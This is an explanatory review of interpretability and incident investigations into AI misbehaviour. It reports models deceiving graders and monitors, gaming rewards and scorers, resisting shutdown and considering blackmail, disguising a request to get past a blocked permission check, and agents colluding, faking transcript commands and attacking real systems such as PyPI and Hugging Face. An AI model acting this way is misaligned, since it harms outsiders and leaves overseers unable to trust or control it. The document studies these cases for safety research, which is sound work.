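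The descriptions often include false details. For a passage on Korean history, one description included a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects or intends that way. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

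Researchers have still used the descriptions to find causes they could confirm by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. When one user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning, the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In five transcripts where the model switched languages, the descriptions named the new language well before the model used it. The training data explained where the behavior came from, but nobody traced the steps that produced it in a particular answer.

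The computation required limits how much of an agent's trajectory researchers can read this way. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Questions to an activation, and words a model might say

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question instead of writing an open description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models on about a million examples. Some asked about a model's instructions, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words before or after the point where the activation came from. To feed in an activation v, they add it to the oracle's residual stream h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

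h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

A question can also prompt an oracle to invent a plausible answer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced vague and invented answers by using better training questions, but the oracles still often invented answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only cases where at least eight answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. They add that in many settings a person could learn as much from the chain of thought.

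In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a cheaper tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, and average this over many positions in 1,000 texts. If J is the resulting matrix and W is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, the score for every token comes from

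W · norm(J h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The web-agent study converted middle-layer activations into word scores without J, which assumes that all layers represent things in the same way.

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few J-lens directions. When they suppressed it, models still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning, so the J-space seems to hold intermediate results that many parts of the network use. Well-practised computations can bypass it, so a harmful habit that training had made automatic might never appear in the J-lens.

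The lens also covers only single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so it shows up as "black". To get a direction for a longer word, the researchers had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it. They averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages and computed

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_word − μ),

where μ_word is the average for that word, μ is the average for all words, Σ describes how the activations vary together, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. This template lens can show "blackmail" in full. When the researchers exchanged the directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, the model changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, before the intermediate ideas that led to it.

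The tools can give conflicting results. In the conversation about vodka, the J-lens showed no Russian words before "vodka", but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian. The champagne test supports the autoencoder's descriptions, since something other than the vodka must have prompted the Russian reply. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, since it will produce many false positives and may miss something important.

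### A rigged calculator and a reward for even numbers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to study how Opus 4.6 handled a wrong result from a tool. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that earlier result.

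An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and the model gave this earlier result more weight than the tool's output when it wrote its answer. The graph traces part of how the model reached its decision, which is the third of the four meanings of an explanation. It explains why the model chose 491, but not why it omitted 492. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model noticing the conflict rather than planning to deceive.

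In a second test, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd one. This comparison shows that the choice depended on the line, without requiring a look inside the model.

The descriptions also included a reward for choosing even numbers, a possible intermediate step in the decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at the end of that line of code and steered the model with the difference. The model then chose odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random steering vector. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit contained no odd numbers for the steering to promote. The experiment identified a state that contributed to the decision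 and that the researchers could edit to change it. However, the behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

Models often recognise staged scenarios, and may behave better because of it. In one scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

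To measure such suspicions more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned one. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. It also mostly fell when they made the prompts more realistic. The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't give the probability that a model believes it is being tested.

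The most direct experiment on a harmful choice used the J-lens. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six versions of the blackmail scenario, 30 times each. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", and also "fake" and "fictional". They then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words from the model's activations at every token.

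The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. In those 13, the model treated the shutdown as real and concluded that blackmail was its only option. Zero in 180 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported comparison is with runs in which the researchers removed nothing. Comparing the results with runs in which they removed the same number of unrelated directions would show how much of the increase came from merely disturbing the model.

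The experiment explains the decision in two ways. It provides a way to change the decision, and it indicates that the model would sometimes have decided differently if it had not recognised the test. Rewriting the scenario would give less clear evidence of this, because the model might still have recognised the test, and the new wording could have affected the decision in other ways. How recognising a test leads to a refusal remains unknown. The model still refused in 167 of the 180 runs, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on suspecting a test.

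The same researchers also changed internal states through training. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through agent tasks, asked it to reflect on questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it only on the reflections. Its behaviour then improved on tasks where nobody asked it to reflect, and words such as "honest" and "ethical" appeared in its J-space. When they ablated 63 directions for such words, the model's score on a test of deception rose from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing part of the improvement and showing that these states had contributed to it.

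### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far, but also reports rare and serious misbehaviour by early internal versions. One broke out of a restricted environment and publicised how, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Another, when asked to stop one evaluation job, stopped others as well.

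In another case, a safeguard in Claude Code blocked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising the request, which the safeguard also blocked. During these episodes, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. In the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was aware of its deception even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

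That conclusion relies heavily on the features' names. In a test similar to the one with the rigged calculator, the J-lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned a wrong result, apparently because the system prompt described tool calls as private. A feature for concealment may likewise be active because the situation involves secrecy rather than because the model intends to deceive. The disguised request makes intent more plausible here, but that evidence comes from the model's behaviour rather than its features. Researchers would have to change the feature to learn whether it contributed to the action.

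Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another example from Mythos Preview's training. The instructions prohibited macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code), but the model used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The false statement is visible in the code. The descriptions added a motive, since they referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. Neither the grader nor the motive appeared in the model's written output. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic also found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested, according to a quotation from the card in jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*. Good behaviour in those transcripts is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would act in ordinary use.

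### Shutdown resistance explained from the prompt

The safety organisation Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated a similar scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only the model's written reasoning and changes to the prompt. The model had to request a series of maths problems and submit an answer to each. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately.

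| Condition | Runs that complied |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt says a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Prompt also says that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original prompt, but shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

Each figure is based on 1,000 runs. In the second condition, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning included finishing the maths or saving its progress. The researchers inferred that it was unclear to Gemini which instruction came first. They wrote the third prompt to test this, because written reasoning can be misleading, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition. The clarified prompts also produced full compliance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

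The researchers therefore predicted and changed the decision, and identified the conditions under which the models would have complied. They did this without tracing any steps inside the network, which wasn't necessary because the likely cause was a sentence in the prompt that they could rewrite. In the blackmail experiment, the suspected cause was a belief that the model formed itself, so nobody could simply delete it from the text.

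How well a clear instruction works depends on its wording and placement. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their own rules there. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified wording and found it less effective than their own.

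People also disagree about what the explanation implies. A commenter on the study argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is already showing the dangerous kind of reasoning. The commenter's reasons were that shutdown would interfere with almost any goal and that developers can't write an instruction for every case. One of the researchers replied that protecting a particular task is different from having a general drive to survive, and that the experiment provides no real evidence of such a drive.

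It provides limited evidence against such a drive too, because Gemini may not have believed the threat. Gemini raised the possibility in its reasoning that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs under the original prompt, and in 89% of those with the advance warning. Its perfect compliance with a threat to wipe the model is less reassuring if it took the threat for a puzzle. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the directions for "fake" and "fictional" removed, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, but they would need access to Gemini's activations.

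## Investigations of real incidents involving agents

Gemini may have mistaken a staged threat for a puzzle. In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems, in most cases while writing that the systems were part of an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tries to explain this behavior using the models' written reasoning, their answers to follow-up questions, resampling and readings of their activations. Other investigators have studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute and an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. Nobody appears to have traced a circuit for any of the actions in these incidents.

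### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The prompts did not limit where the models could search. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

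- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It went looking elsewhere, broke into another organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company.
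- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by mistake. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it later entered an outsider's system.

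Anthropic first reported three of these incidents on 30 July, before it had found the one involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed them mainly to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. That belief was arguably reasonable, so the failure was more operational than a matter of alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed what the company still didn't know, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real.

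In September, Anthropic withdrew the July account. It conceded that it had been too confident about what the models believed, since its only evidence was their own statements. It now attributes the attacks to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

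### Written reasoning and fresh readings of the evidence

Mythos 5 wrote at action 81 of 1,881 that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided it was probably on a simulated internet. According to the July account, it gave two reasons: it didn't recognise the authorities that had certified its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners later installed its package, it described them as scripted actors.

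The researchers tested whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real by showing each tool output from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1%. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

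The gap shows that the model's context changed how it read the evidence, but probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether each output was real, whereas nobody had asked the original. The fresh copies also hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access, which even an unbiased reader would have given some weight. Showing them that statement would have made the test fairer.

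The researchers also found five places where Mythos 5 responded to signs of realism by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. It wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them, so they are only slight evidence that it didn't care whether the internet was real.

### Follow-up questions

Researchers question a model about a past action by cutting the transcript at that point and inserting a message, as though a person had interrupted the run. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

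Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real effect. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package. At about action 1,690, the harness shortened the model's history for the second time, and the share rose to about 40%. The model's weights stayed the same, so the change must have come from the text in its context, but the researchers didn't establish which part of the text caused it.

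The wording of the question also mattered: the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described it as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most.

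Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. But the answers may not be reports of a settled belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described a method of addition that it hadn't used. Mythos 5 may likewise have composed each answer to suit the question, so the contradictions don't prove that it was hiding anything.

### Resampling edited transcripts

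Resampling tests what caused an action without relying on the model's account of itself. The researchers choose a point shortly before the action, edit one part of the preceding text, and run the model many times from both the original and the edited version. A language model then grades whether each run includes the action. The effect of the edit is

P(action | edited text) − P(action | original text).

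The researchers have another Claude model make up the tools' responses so that they can follow the model for several steps. The method resembles activation patching, but it changes a piece of text instead of an activation. It explains a decision by identifying a condition under which the agent would have decided differently.

Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was still investigating what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Anthropic added signs that the systems were real to some runs, and signs that they were fake to others. At action 67, the signs of realism raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever signs it saw. From action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, and the edits had no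 clear effect. In one run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

Anthropic concludes that knowing it might cause real harm was not enough to deter the model, but the added signs of realism may not have changed the model's beliefs very much. When the researchers ended these runs by asking whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model answered that they would or might in 17% of cases, compared with 10% without the added signs, and the margins of error overlap. The edit made the model mention the possibility of real effects far more often, but the model may still have considered a simulation much more likely.

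In a further experiment that supports this reading, the researchers added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Its decision therefore did depend on whether the systems were real, but only when the text made this explicit. That is still a serious failing in an agent that can harm outsiders, because real evidence is seldom so explicit.

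The researchers also suspected that the model kept going partly because it had already started. They inserted a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between reading this message and reaching the harmful action.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
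| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Immediately before | 90% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also found it in the research model and Opus 4.7. All the percentages are multiples of 5, so there may have been as few as 20 replays per row. With so few, the differences among the middle three rows could easily be chance, but the difference between 40% and 90% probably isn't. The experiment doesn't separate momentum from recency, since an instruction might have less effect the further back it is, whatever text follows it. Putting three turns of unrelated text after the reminder would test that.

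More generally, resampling explains a decision only given the agent's earlier actions, including any harmful ones, because every replay starts with those actions already in the agent's context. It doesn't explain what led to them. The model may also detect that the edits and invented tool responses are artificial.

### Readings of Mythos 5's activations

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's activations for signs of doubt that didn't appear in the model's written output. It used natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in text, and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word.

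In sentences where the model called the environment simulated, the lens showed words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control passages, although the sentences contained no such hedging. The autoencoder's descriptions also sometimes contradicted the model's text. At 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, a description indicated that the environment was real. For example, when the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, one description was that a real payment page had loaded.

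The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions may simply be accurate summaries of the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. The company considers the white-box results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

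Even that verdict rests on weak or missing comparisons. The difference in uncertainty words is 3.4 percentage points, and they were fairly common in the control passages too. Anthropic gives no baseline for the 44 actions, though researchers could get one by counting how often the descriptions call systems real in a simulated exercise. The "real" signal may also have come from the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions and starts as a copy of the model under study. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 called most of the same evidence real, so the descriptions may reflect the verbalizer's own judgment of a web page rather than a doubt the agent had.

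Anthropic read these activations but reports no experiment that changed them. In the blackmail scenario, researchers removed the directions for "fake" and "fictional", and the model's decision changed. A comparable test would strengthen or remove the signal for doubt and measure how often the model still published the package. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the doubt, even if it was genuine, affected the decision.

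Of its four methods, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since trusting the written reasoning had misled the company in July. One of its automated monitors had the same problem, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. For results that depend on a language model's grading, the company has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, which resampling provides.

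### Different reasons in the other incidents

The same outward behaviour, an attack on an outsider, turned out to depend on different things in different models.

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | Edit with little effect on its actions | Edits that changed its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Signs that the systems were real | A plain statement that the host was real |
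| Research model | Part of a replica of the internet | None reported | A fictitious company name, or a statement about realism inserted into its reasoning |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | A record showing that the company had existed for years | A notice that access was not permitted, or a message from the operator forbidding it |

The research model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly decided that it wasn't. In its written reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign of a real system, whereas a separate copy of the model treated 66% that way. When the researchers replayed the period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

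In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that this model, its most recent, had stopped once it recognised a real company. Resampling suggested that this was luck, because the model backed off within ten actions of recognising the company in only 5.5% of replays. If each further ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But if the same misjudgement carried over from one set of ten actions to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

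When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the rate fell to zero. The model stopped every time they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. What this model wrote in its chain of thought could evidently determine what it did. When the instructions included a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used the command in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was down.

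The research model's activations gave another faint hint of rationalisation. In 225 of 300 answers, the model wrote that it wouldn't act against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it continued with its task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans. The autoencoder's descriptions consistently suggested rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model treated the targets as real and stopped. If that comparison used only the remaining 15 answers, it is weak evidence, since the same rate would produce fewer than one case among them on average.

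Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, both in its reasoning and in 89% of its answers to a direct question. It also claimed to be authorised 75% of the time, usually on the theory that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. It interacted with the company's system in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% when proof was added that the business was long established. The rate fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading data, when the system gave notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when a message from the operator prohibited access.

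Anthropic infers that the model's behaviour depended on a belief that it was authorised. This fits the results well, although a prohibition could also work simply as a command, whatever the model had believed before. In only 1.5% of replays, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission. Yet when researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it said every time that it had none.

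The early version of Opus 4.6 is the least studied of the four. It never wrote that its environment was simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic is less concerned about this case because the model tried eight times to abandon the task.

### The search for a cause in training

The cause of a model's biased reasoning may lie in its training rather than in any single run. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for mild cases of such reasoning, in which the model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. A classifier flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had consistently rewarded this, the rate should have risen. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They were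 simulated, which could have taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did find that training on deliberately impossible tasks, which reward the model for accepting failure, can reduce the bias. It had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. When researchers took a version of the model from midway through training and trained it with more such tasks, its average score in simulated tests fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same starting point, scored about 4.1. This shows that the training could have reduced the bias, but it doesn't show where the bias came from.

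Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, or learning to score well on a task without doing it properly. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on environments that encourage it. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the variant attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. Reward hacking in training can therefore produce attacks of this kind, but nobody has shown that it produced the ones in Anthropic's incidents.

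METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. Its later publications about the company cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research.

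### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, so a misconfiguration can't explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. The Record noted that the model mainly deceived people, whereas the earlier incidents involved breaking into systems.

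Anthropic and the institute investigated separately. Anthropic's assessment examines one transcript in depth and then the other eight. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated replications of the exercise, analysed its reasoning and asked it about the scope of its task. They found that it often described the people it was targeting as simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

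This is stronger evidence of recklessness than the resampling at action 67, where the model seldom acknowledged that it might affect real people. It still doesn't show that the model had the harm in mind when it attacked, because a direct question may prompt a judgement the model wouldn't otherwise make. Opus 4.7 gave up its claim to be authorised only when asked where the authorisation came from.

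Replications are also inherently difficult to interpret because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct. Anthropic had the same problem when it recreated its own incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 simulated runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Mythos 5 had used the same excuse on the real internet, which is a good reason to follow that advice.

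### The attack on Hugging Face

Explaining the OpenAI incident requires accounting for the behaviour of more than a thousand agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, with a contribution from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

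The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They traced messages to the agents that wrote them and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents.

From this they pieced together what had led to the break-in. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the benchmark's research paper, they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

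Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely. The agents weren't confused about what was real. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

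This account is less certain than an account of a single agent, for two reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that a plainly deceptive action was deceptive. The agents had also learned to make their transcripts show one command while the system ran another. At least 96 transcripts contain such fakes, and all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. More extensive tampering would also undermine resampling, because a replay would start from events that never happened.

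The investigators report no resampling and no analysis of activations. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and neither the investigators nor OpenAI's researchers could query it. The agents' false belief that a scorer would read their transcripts may have led to the attack, but nobody could test this by rerunning an agent with a message saying that no scorer would.

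## Blind audits and monitors that read activations

In a blind audit, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Unlike in a real incident, the cause is known, so the organisers can check each explanation against it and count how often each tool leads to the right answer.

### A model that plays to its graders

In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind audit on a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). Researchers have since repeated the exercise with AI agents as auditors.

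Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of the flawed model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training text included documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models (the models that score answers during training). These included favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its habits exploit its graders' errors, not just notice the habits.

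Earlier successes had depended on access to the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded only when the autoencoder had been trained on text that included the documents about the invented paper, so it may have been little more than a way of searching those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text only.

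Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the habit labelled as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had features for individual biases, but none for the general idea that reward models are biased.

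The verbalizer had started as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained information about the invented paper and may have added the label itself. The label would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the model was representing the bias when it wrote the recipe. The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't capture the general concept. Choosing the layer was the closest any audit described here came to needing knowledge of a circuit, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

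The agents that could search only the early training text didn't need the autoencoder. They often looked up "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they concentrated on the later stages, and the autoencoder helped them.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test, a set of 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted the behaviour through either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

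The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Auditor chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
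| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the auditor. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Five of the tools used the model's activations: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, and a method that converts activations directly into word scores. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Natural language autoencoders were not among the tools, so the results don't contradict those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

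The sparse autoencoder did help with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the autoencoder, and in 15 with the best black-box tools.

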